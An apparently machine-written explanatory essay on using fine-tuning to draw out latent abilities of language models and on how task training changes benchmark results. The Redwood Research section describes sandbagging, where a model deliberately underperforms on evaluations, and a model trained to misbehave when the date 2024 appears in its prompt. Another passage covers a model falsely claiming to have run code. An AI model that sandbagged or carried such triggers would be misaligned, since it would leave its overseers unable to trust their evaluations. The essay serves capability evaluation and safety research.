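# Fine-tuning as a way to find out what an AI model can do

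## What it means to elicit an ability by fine-tuning

In AI testing, elicitation is any effort to make a model show the best performance it is capable of on a task. Most elicitation is prompting, in which an evaluator writes instructions, perhaps adds some examples, and reads the model's response. Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The evaluator takes a language model that has already been through pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text, trains it a little more on the task, and then measures its performance. The extra work is worthwhile because a model can have a latent ability, one that it does not show under ordinary prompting, and an evaluator who only prompts may report that ability as missing.

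In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the language model LLaMa 65B on 1,000 prompts paired with good answers. The resulting model handled many questions well but was unreliable when a prompt specified the structure of the answer. Asked for a coffee-shop marketing plan with five named parts, it wrote an executive summary and a list of what such a plan would include, but did not write the five parts. The team then added six training examples with formatting constraints, such as a product page under set headings, none of which was a marketing plan. After training with these examples, the model wrote the coffee-shop plan under the requested headings, including a monthly budget.

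An evaluator may conclude from this that the model's earlier failure was a poor guide to what it could be trained to do, and that it needed very little training to do it. Six examples about layout cannot have taught the model much about marketing, so the content of the plan very probably came from earlier training. But Zhou and colleagues tried only a few questions of this kind and gave no success rate, so the case does not show how good the model is at such tasks in general. It also does not show whether the model could already follow a prescribed structure or learned to do so from the six examples.

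In a similar experiment, the same team added 30 sample dialogues to the 1,000 single exchanges, trained again from the pretrained model, and held ten conversations with each version. Failed replies fell from 15 in 42 to 1 in 46. They took this as support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which format to use with people.

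### How fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate demonstrations, which are worked answers to a task. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer y, the training program computes the loss −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives that answer. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss. If the model already gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1, the loss is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

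An epoch is one pass through all the examples. Zhou and colleagues ran 15. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid abilities in models and then tried to elicit them. They also found that many epochs worked best.

Repetition makes it easy for a model to memorise its examples, so the evaluator tests it on a held-out set of problems that are not used in training. Zhou and colleagues used 50 held-out prompts to choose which saved copy of the model to keep, and a separate 300 for the final test, because the chosen copy's score on the first 50 would overstate its ability. The choice of measure also mattered. As training went on, the model became worse at predicting the exact text of held-out answers, which is normally a sign of memorising, but the quality of its own answers, as graded by ChatGPT, went up.

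Reinforcement learning (RL) can do without demonstrations. The model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. With a checkable reward, the scorer is a program: 1 if the final number in a maths answer is right or the code passes its tests, 0 otherwise. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and this penalty makes it possible to write down where the training is heading. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give the standard result. If p₀(y|x) is the original model's probability of answer y, R(x,y) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty, the best possible outcome is

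q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β).

Training of this kind multiplies the model's existing odds of giving a right answer. Suppose a model gets a problem right once in 100 attempts, and β is 0.2. The factor exp(1/0.2) is about 148, so the odds rise from 1:99 to about 148:99, a success rate of 60%. If the model starts from one success in a million, the same factor raises its success rate to only about 0.015%. In practice the second model does even worse, because if it never produces a right answer during training, there is nothing to reinforce.

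Either method can adjust every parameter, which takes a lot of computing in a large model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes less, because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Where the model has a weight matrix W, the tuned version uses W + BA (up to a scaling constant), where B and A are two long, thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. B and A, whose shorter side is typically 16, hold about 131,000 between them, or 0.8% as many. The evaluator can also remove the added weights afterward. Training for one task can damage performance on another, as *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) warns people who use language models to mark exams, so an evaluator testing several abilities does better to start from the original model each time.

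### Possessing an ability and exhibiting it

Greenblatt and colleagues define having an ability informally, since they knew of no rigorous definition. A model *exhibits* an ability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the ability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. In their example of translating single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because the model then only has to look the words up. If a model possesses an ability but a developer or auditor does not know the prompt that brings it out, the ability is *hidden* from them.

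Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability under this definition, because there may always be a better prompt that nobody has found. The definition also considers only prompts, so a model that no reasonable prompt could get to translate lacks the ability, even if it would translate well after training on four examples. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that their definition covers abilities a customer could misuse through prompts alone, or a misaligned model could use by itself, and leaves out abilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out. The looser phrase "latent ability" covers both kinds.

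Evaluators care about abilities that appear only after fine-tuning because other people can fine-tune too. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) notes that developers try to train harmful abilities away, and that further fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can bring them back. Anyone can attempt this with an open-weight model such as Llama 2, whose parameters are free to download, with leaked weights, or through a fine-tuning service like the one OpenAI offered for GPT-3.5. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, and so cannot check what these people would find.

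Fine-tuning also reduces the evaluator's need to search for the right prompt but doesn't remove it. The LessWrong forum post *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* tested how well GPT-3.5 chose chess moves. Some prompts gave the game so far as a single block in standard notation, while others split the same moves into alternating messages between a user and the assistant. Before fine-tuning, the share of illegal moves ranged from roughly 5% with the best prompt to a little over 25% with the worst prompt that reliably produced moves. Fine-tuning largely removed the differences between wordings of the single-block prompt, but the split format stayed clearly worse. None of the fine-tuned models played legally as often as a related model built to continue text rather than chat. Without any fine-tuning, that model made illegal moves in about 0.25% of positions as Black and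 0.1% as White.

Commenters objected that the title is too strong. The training may have been too short, OpenAI's service may use a very light LoRA, and chess notation could be a special case, since GPT-3.5 had probably seen many games in that exact format. These objections are fair, and they show how a fine-tuning run can fall short even when the model has the ability, so a low score after one run in one format is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

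### Two things an evaluator may want to bound

The appropriate amount of training depends on what the evaluator is worried about. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes that call for much the same techniques.

*Human-bounding* elicitation sets an upper limit on what a person could get from the model by modifying it, for instance by fine-tuning it or building software around it. A red team, made up of testers who play the attackers, stands in for the people the developer fears. The limit holds if the red team is at least as capable as those people. The essay imagines 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. No such team could stand in for the entire machine-learning research community, so a developer who permanently releases a model's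 weights has to forecast how methods will improve.

*Generalization-bounding* elicitation sets a limit on what the model itself might do in deployment that it did not do in the test, because something in real use unlocks the behaviour. The main worry is sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. Fine-tuning helps if a model that would sandbag on the test problems would also sandbag on the training problems, where poor answers raise the loss and training can remove the behaviour. Redwood Research gives an example of how this can fail. Ten dangerous tasks are split evenly between a training set and a test set, and the model underperforms only on the task about colluding with other models. If that task is in the test set, training never penalizes the underperformance.

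If fine-tuning itself taught the model an ability, how much that matters depends on the purpose of the test. In a human-bounding test the result can still be valid, because an attacker with the same data and money could have taught the model the same thing, so the red team has measured a real risk. In a generalization-bounding test it can make the result useless. Redwood Research's example is a model trained to evade safety testing by behaving badly when the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn to do this, and its success would not be evidence of what it would have done without the training. The evaluator can make the training tasks less like the test tasks, so that the model learns less from them that helps on the test, but then the model might again sandbag on the test tasks alone.

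### Training can teach as well as reveal

A model may score better after fine-tuning because the training brought out an ability it already had or because the training taught it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in general terms. A latent ability and an absent one can start from the same score under prompting, and more training data can raise accuracy in both cases, so accuracy does not distinguish them. The paper proposes measuring, in bits, how much usable information the model absorbed. The distinction matters for safety because someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, whereas teaching a new one requires more information, and the size of that barrier is easier to predict.

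Li and Liu argue that whether a model was trained with SFT or RL does not settle whether the training drew out an old ability or produced a new one. SFT demonstrations that come from a stronger model or an extensive search may contain behaviour that the trained model would practically never have produced. RL with a strong penalty for drift mostly reweights answers that were already within reach. They propose asking instead whether the original model could have produced the behaviour within a finite budget of samples and computation. This is a better question, but the answer depends on the budget. A solution that turns up once in 1,000 attempts is likely to be found in 10,000 attempts but not in ten.

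*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no later training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining, so pretraining sets the ceiling on performance. The premise is true almost by definition of "elicit", but the conclusion does not follow, because later training can also add new capabilities.

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) built an experiment in which a model has to learn something new from fine-tuning and also use what it already knew. They took facts that language models know, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer a random new label, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned models on the labels for some of the places (Paris goes with "crab"), without mentioning continents, and asked about places that were not in the training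 data. A model can only learn the arbitrary link between Europe and "crab" from the training, but to answer "crab" for Munich, one of the held-out places, it has to draw on its earlier knowledge that Munich and Paris are on the same continent.

All 11 models reached perfect accuracy on the training items after 20 epochs. Accuracy on held-out items varied across the 70 kinds of fact. It correlated more strongly with how easily a linear classifier could read the facts off the original model's internal state (0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model) than with whether the original model could recall them (0.63 to 0.74). A model may thus be able to state a fact when prompted and still fail to use it in a new task after fine-tuning, which gives an evaluator another reason to distrust a low score.

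When items have little structure in common, training a model on some of them barely improves its answers on the rest. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports on a model trained to match terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, with their identifier codes. After training, the model got right only 5.8% of the unseen terms that it had got wrong before. Success was much more likely for the only 40 terms where random sampling had produced the correct code at least once before training. Those gains look like elicitation. For pairs in the training set, a right answer could reflect either elicitation or new learning.

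Whether fine-tuning elicits a behaviour or teaches it can depend on the amount of training. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, on examples of three behaviours. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made the model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When they trained only 5% of a LoRA's parameters, the false claims reached 64% of the level that full LoRA training produced, and the other two behaviours stayed at zero. When they trained all the LoRA's parameters, this difference between the behaviours disappeared. The study measured tendencies rather than abilities (a model that never lashes out can still write an angry sentence on request), so the 5% figure doesn't indicate how much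 training an ability test should use. The results do show that enough training can leave an evaluator unable to tell a model that already had a behaviour from one that has just learned it.

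## Language benchmarks, from task training to prompting and back

Researchers used to train a language model on a benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, combined a range of existing language-understanding tasks into one test, and entrants trained on the examples that came with each task. The team deliberately included some tasks with few examples, to favour models that carry general knowledge of language from one task to another. A few months later, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, added a single output layer to their pretrained model for each task and fine-tuned the result, which raised the best GLUE score by 7.7 points to 80.5%. BERT had no meaningful score before task training, because the added layer started with random weights.

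*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, replaced task-specific training with prompting. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a few-shot prompt contains several. The model's parameters stay the same throughout. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score beat the best fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory. The paper left fine-tuning GPT-3 to future work.

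Prompting became the norm because it is much easier. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, can perform many tasks without being changed, which takes less computing than updating it for each one. Benchmarks also no longer needed thousands of training examples. But this meant that models were no longer equally prepared by training on the same examples just before the test. In direct evaluation, which means testing a model as released by prompting alone, each model's preparation depends on what its developer included in earlier training, and developers often don't disclose that.

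### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much the unequal preparation matters. They use "training on the test task" for any practice that uses knowledge of a test's tasks in training. The test questions themselves need not appear in the training data, as they do when test data leaks and a model can repeat memorised answers. For example, the developers of Qwen 1.5 mixed instruction examples into pretraining, and the StableLM 2 developers rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their data mix partly by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, and they doubt that anyone could reliably detect or forbid it. They propose training every model on the task before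 comparing them.

They took 56 base models (pretrained models without chat training) of 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split them at November 2023, around the time when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. The tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of world knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that take several steps. To compare models of different sizes, the team fitted

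A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is the computing spent on pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to climb above chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal pretraining compute. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models gained far more from this training, and afterwards the gap between newer and older models was half a point on each test, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

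Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also produced the lead artificially. They fine-tuned some older models and left others unchanged. The fine-tuned models then scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. The gap closed when both groups were given further task training.

The newer models' lead on MMLU came mostly from being better at answering multiple-choice questions, not necessarily from knowing more. In a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, the prompt lists the options and the model picks one. In a *cloze* test, the prompt omits the list. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as its answer. Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school-level questions) and HellaSwag (common sense), normally use the cloze method, and on these the older and newer models differed by at most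 slightly more than a point. When the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. When they ran MMLU as a cloze test, the gap shrank to under a point. Memorised MMLU questions could not explain a lead that also appears on other benchmarks when their format changes.

Under direct evaluation, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored at about chance. After the same training, the three families followed nearly the same curve. An evaluator who had only prompted the Pythia models would have reported no ability on either test. It is less clear that the Pythia models had the ability all along, because 600,000 examples is a lot of training (the *LIMA* experiment used 1,000) and could have taught them a good deal of maths. But scores after training still rose steadily with pretraining compute, so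 whatever the models had gained in pretraining continued to matter.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability *emergent* when models perform at chance up to a certain scale and then improve quickly. Emergence makes dangerous abilities hard to anticipate, because they can't be predicted from the performance of smaller models. Some of the suddenness comes from testing models without first training them on the task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, for older models on MMLU, scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² floating-point operations of pretraining. After the models had trained on 64,000 task examples, the rise began at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twentieth as much. That is roughly the difference between a Pythia model of 6.9 billion parameters and one of 410 million. A linear fit of accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation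 before this training and 95% after it.

The sudden rise on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced accuracy with a graded measure. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found the same in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. An older explanation of emergence, that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual improvement, therefore cannot fully explain the rise on MMLU.

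Snell and colleagues then used the effect of fine-tuning to make forecasts. They described each model by its pretraining loss L, which measures how badly it predicts text, and fitted the score on a task as a flat line with an elbow:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B.

A model whose loss is above E scores at the floor, B. Below E, scores start to rise. When the team fine-tuned on more examples, the elbow moved toward weaker models, and the position of the elbow followed

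E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, a and C are constants fitted to the data. They ran this curve back down to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt. The result predicts how good a model has to be before it can do the task from the prompt alone.

To test the method, they fitted the curve on copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model saved at different points in its pretraining. With prompting alone, these copies scored close to chance on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, which the team had left out of the fit, could do all four tasks by the end of pretraining. On each task, the predicted elbow fell within 0.1 nats (the unit of the loss) of the true one. The team then left out the stronger copies as well, to measure how far ahead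 the forecast worked. It worked up to 4.3 times the compute ahead on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

Snell and colleagues also made a prediction for a harder case, the coding benchmark APPS, but could not check it. With prompting, the largest LLaMA 2 model, at 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. They fine-tuned the three available sizes and predicted from the results that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to solve the problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They estimated that the 70- and 325-billion-parameter models would differ by only 0.15 nats of loss, so an error of 0.1 nats, which counted as a success in the earlier tests, would be a large one at that scale.

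The forecast gives little warning because it reaches only two to four times the compute. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI had made predictions across a 1,000-fold increase in compute, but for abilities that smaller models already showed. They also leave open why fine-tuning moves the elbow. It may speed up a change that was already under way inside the model, or it may bring out an ability that was already there. The forecast works without settling this question. If a model fails when prompted but succeeds after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, an evaluator has some reason to expect that a somewhat stronger model will succeed when prompted.

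### Train-before-test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned equal preparation into a general procedure and checked whether it makes different benchmarks rank models more similarly. They used 61 open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters, from six families, and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. They fine-tuned every model separately for every benchmark with a small LoRA, for five epochs at each of three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, which left 1,464 fine-tuned models to test.

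They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Take any two models. Two benchmarks agree about the pair if both put the same model ahead. Then

τ = (pairs they agree on − pairs they disagree on) / all pairs,

which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 when the benchmarks agree on half the pairs, and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the share of pairs ranked alike is (1 + τ)/2. Under direct evaluation the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically agreed on 76% of pairs. After the training it was 0.76, or 88%. Among 61 models there are 1,830 pairs, so the number on which two benchmarks contradict each other fell from about 440 to about 220.

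Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Natural Questions Open, a question-answering test whose direct rankings had little in common with those of the other benchmarks, went from an average τ of 0.23 to 0.74. Agreement between the two maths benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Putting five worked examples in the prompt also raised the overall average, but only to 0.61. Zhang and colleagues regard such prompting as a weaker form of the same preparation.

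For base models, the team has good evidence against the possibility that fine-tuning imposes the agreement, for example by favouring models that happen to respond well to LoRA. Before any fine-tuning, they ranked the base models by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after the release of every model in the study. That ranking matched the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning with an average τ of 0.78. For models that had already been through instruction training, the figure was only 0.51.

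The more serious weakness is that much of the agreement reflects model size. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, equal training raised τ from 0.19 to just 0.28, which means that two benchmarks agreed on 64% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Among models of 9 to 10 billion parameters, τ rose from 0.15 to 0.43. Equal training improved agreement in every size group, but it helps someone choosing between two models of similar size far less than the headline figure suggests. Safety evaluators also usually want to know whether one particular model can do a task, and they can't learn that from a consistent ranking.

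### Equal preparation without a training set

Train-before-test needs suitable training data, and many benchmarks have none. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that the choice of substitute data can greatly affect the results. They fine-tuned a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 1,000 examples from each of four public reasoning datasets in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset, which could easily be more than the difference between two models being compared.

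Their alternative uses RL in two stages. In the first, the model trains on a single question with a known answer, which mainly teaches it the task's format. Other researchers had already found that RL on one example can improve a model's maths. In the second stage, the model trains on the benchmark's own questions, without their answers. It writes 32 responses to each question, and the program takes the most common final answer as correct and rewards the responses that gave it. If 14 of the 32 responses give "12" and no other answer is as common, training makes "12" more likely, whether or not it is right.

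This can only help if the model's most common answer is usually correct. Wang and Heckel tested the method on hospital cases with four possible diagnoses. When they skipped the first stage for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general-purpose model, it learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. The vote was then unanimous and the reward nearly perfect, but accuracy was 25%. With both stages and one labelled case per diagnosis, accuracy on the same cases rose from 21.9% to 42.3% for Google's Gemma-3-1B and from 69.4% to 86% for the medical model MedGemma-3-4B. Two Qwen3 models reached roughly the level of human doctors.

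Training on the test questions resembles a practice that benchmark designers forbid. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel split MATH500 in half, trained models on 250 questions and tested them on the other 250. Across a range of models, scores on the unseen half were only slightly lower than on the half used for training, so the models were not just settling on answers to particular questions. They may have got better at this kind of maths in general, but they were given no correct answers beyond the first, so most of the improvement had to come from what they could already do.

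Wang and Heckel compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a range of variants that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the original papers' scores, the variants beat the base model by 27 points on average. After Wang and Heckel applied their two stages to every model, the gap nearly disappeared, and the base model outscored several variants. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task.

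The size of that change is somewhat uncertain because the earlier scores come from other teams' papers and the later ones from Wang and Heckel's own set-up. Their results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters suggest that the two sets of scores are not fully comparable. On MATH500, the base version rose from a reported 0.6% to 40.5%, while a fine-tuned variant called Oat-Zero fell from a reported 50.0% to 46.3%. Extra training on the test questions may have hurt Oat-Zero, but a stricter set-up could also explain the drop, and would narrow the gap by itself. The base model's 40-point rise is much too large to explain this way, so the main finding probably holds, though the exact figures are in some doubt.

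One group of models, the DeepSeek-R1 distillates, kept a consistent lead after the two stages. DeepSeek had trained them to imitate the worked solutions of its much stronger R1 model. Wang and Heckel suggest that learning from a strong teacher model can add reasoning ability that task preparation alone doesn't. This fits Li and Liu's point about demonstrations from a stronger model.

The method is also fairly quick. On GSM8K with a very small model, direct evaluation took 19 minutes, the two stages plus the test took about two hours, and fine-tuning on a standard maths dataset plus the test took over ten hours. But Wang and Heckel say that majority voting does not suit code generation, where agreement between sampled programs is a poor sign of correctness, and they have not tried it on tasks where the model must act over many steps. Writing code and acting over many steps are among the abilities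 that safety evaluators most want to measure.

### Whether to score the released model or the trained one

An objection to training models before testing them is that users get the model as released. If it needs training before it can answer in the expected form, it fails those users, whatever it could have learned. Zhang and colleagues accept this and keep direct evaluation for judging whether a model is ready to deploy. In the blog post *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang recommends direct rankings for users who want what works best immediately and train-before-test rankings for those who plan to fine-tune.

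That division is sensible, but direct benchmark scores are a weaker guide to everyday use than it implies. Nearly all of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from the format of lettered answer options, which few people use when they ask a chatbot a question. The problem also isn't limited to base models, which people seldom use without further training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran similar experiments on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models and found much the same pattern.

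The objection is weaker when a test is meant to bound what people could do with a model, since attackers can train the model too. A train-before-test score is closer than the released model's score to what attackers could achieve, but Zhang and colleagues did not design it as an upper limit. They gave every model the same modest LoRA training to make the comparison fair, whereas an attacker would use whatever data and method worked best for one model and one goal.

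## Fine-tuning compared with the best prompt

Fine-tuning takes data, computing power and a way to train the model, so an evaluator needs to know how much it adds once the prompting is good. A bad prompt makes the gain look larger than it is, and a prompt can be bad without looking wrong. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a program search for instructions that would make OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths while still describing the task correctly and completely. It found a prompt that scattered trivia among the instructions, such as the fact that honey never spoils. The success rate fell from 76% to 10%, because the model ended most of its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. If someone had compared that score with a fine-tuned model's, the training would have seemed to add a lot of mathematical ability.

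A fair comparison of fine-tuning and prompting uses the same model for both, since two models differ in much more than how someone adapted them. Both methods also need access to the same labelled examples, which can be used as training data for fine-tuning, and can be put in the prompt or used to choose between prompts. Researchers should put similar effort into each method, because a careful search over training settings will usually beat a prompt written in five minutes. They should also use the same held-out test for both, and not use it to choose between prompts or between saved copies of the model.

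### Medical examinations

The best-known comparison does not meet the first of these conditions. It used MedQA, whose test set has 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues at Google, 2023) fine-tuned the general model PaLM 2 to produce Med-PaLM 2. The training data was medical questions and answers, including about 10,000 from MedQA and 183,000 from Indian medical entrance exams. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) developed a prompting method called Medprompt and used it with GPT-4, without changing the model's weights.

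Medprompt first has GPT-4 write out its reasoning for every question in the training set, and discards any reasoning that led to a wrong answer. For each test question, Medprompt finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning. GPT-4 then answers the test question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and Medprompt takes the most common answer as the final one.

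| Model | Special medical training | Prompting | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2 | Yes | Five worked examples | 79.7% |
| Med-PaLM 2 | Yes | Ensemble refinement, 44 responses per question | 85.4% |
| Med-PaLM 2, version tuned on MedQA only | Yes | Best method tried | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 | No | Five worked examples | 81.4% |
| GPT-4-base | No | Five worked examples | 86.1% |
| GPT-4 | No | Medprompt | 90.2% |

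In ensemble refinement, the model writes 11 answers with explanations, reads them all, and writes 33 revised answers. The most common revised answer is the final answer.

GPT-4 with Medprompt beat Med-PaLM 2, the specially trained model, by almost four points, but GPT-4 may have been the stronger model to begin with. GPT-4-base, the version from before OpenAI trained it as an assistant, nearly matched Med-PaLM 2's best score with only five examples in the prompt. Better prompting raised GPT-4's score by 8.8 points and Med-PaLM 2's by 5.7, but these results don't isolate the effect of medical training. Measuring that would require comparing PaLM 2 before and after the training, with an equally good prompt each time.

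Medprompt does better on the other conditions. It drew on labelled training questions, so the prompted model also had task data. Nori and colleagues set aside a random fifth of each of their nine medical datasets until they had finished designing the method. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest, so they had probably not fitted the prompts to the test. They also found that a prompt written for one model may not suit another. GPT-4 scored 86.9% on MedQA when the examples in its prompt included its own explanations, and 83.8% when they included explanations that experts had written for Med-PaLM 2.

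Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, made the comparison that was missing in 2023, though with different models. They paired each medical model with the general model it came from. For each model separately, they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples on validation questions and kept the best. On tests of medical knowledge with three examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 12.4% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and tied in the rest. Some of the losses came from badly formed answers. When the team forced every model to choose an option letter, the share of losses fell to 14.6%, but the share of wins did not rise.

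Jeong and colleagues then fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test. The medical models led by an average of 1.6 points on medical knowledge and had no significant lead on questions about clinical notes. Most of these models came from further pretraining on large collections of medical text, so the result does not carry over directly to fine-tuning on a small set of examples. A weaker comparison was misleading. The medical training looked much more useful when the researchers chose one prompt to suit the medical model, used it for both models, and ignored statistical uncertainty.

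### How many examples a prompt is worth

Prompting and fine-tuning can also work together, because the training examples need wording too. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) measured how much good wording helps. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model, in two ways. One added a new output layer, as with BERT. The other phrased the task as text with a gap. For example, after a passage and a yes-or-no question about it, the model had to fill in "yes" or "no".

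They trained on as few as 10 examples and on increasing numbers up to the full dataset, and recorded accuracy each time. Let n_layer(a) be the number of examples that training with a new layer needs to reach accuracy a, and n_prompt(a) the number that training with a prompt needs. Over the range of accuracies from a₁ to a₂ that both methods reach, the prompt's average advantage is

1/(a₂ − a₁) · ∫ [n_layer(a) − n_prompt(a)] da.

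The prompt was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. It was worth about 750 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and about 280 on RTE, a smaller test similar to MNLI. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the prompt hurt performance by the equivalent of about 420 examples.

These figures measure what a prompt adds to fine-tuning, not how many training examples prompting alone can replace, because Le Scao and Rush fine-tuned the model in both cases. In a further test, they replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. On MNLI, this reduced the prompt's advantage of 3,500 examples by only about 150, since with enough data the model learned what the names stood for. On CB, a dataset of only 250 examples, it reduced an advantage of 90 examples by 78. An evaluator with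 very few examples should therefore phrase the task in words the model already understands. The choice between several sensible prompts mattered less, and usually made less difference than random variation between training runs.

### The same sixteen examples in the prompt or in training

Earlier studies often compared a small fine-tuned model with a large prompted one, in one case 500 times its size. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, used the same models for both fine-tuning and in-context learning, which is another name for few-shot prompting. They took seven OPT models of 125 million to 30 billion parameters and gave each one 16 labelled examples, either in the prompt or as training data for 40 epochs. They repeated this with ten random draws of examples.

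Fine-tuning and prompting did about equally well on ordinary test questions from MNLI and RTE. The team also tested both on harder questions, designed to catch models that decide whether one sentence follows from another by counting shared words. After learning from RTE examples, the fine-tuned models scored 12 points higher than the prompted ones at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 points higher at 13 billion, but 2 points lower at 30 billion.

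Fine-tuning looked even better when Mosbach and colleagues used the harder questions to choose which saved copy of each model to keep. But those questions were also the test data. They found that 50 of them would have been enough to choose well, which makes the procedure more realistic, but that is still three times as many examples as the models had learned from.

Sixteen examples were sometimes too few for either method. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models beat the score from always giving the more common answer, and most of the prompted models fell below it. More examples helped fine-tuning, but they could not be added to the prompt, since 32 RTE examples exceeded OPT's maximum input length. Newer models accept far longer prompts, so this advantage of fine-tuning has shrunk. The prompts were also basic and did not ask the models to reason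 step by step.

### Models that hide an ability

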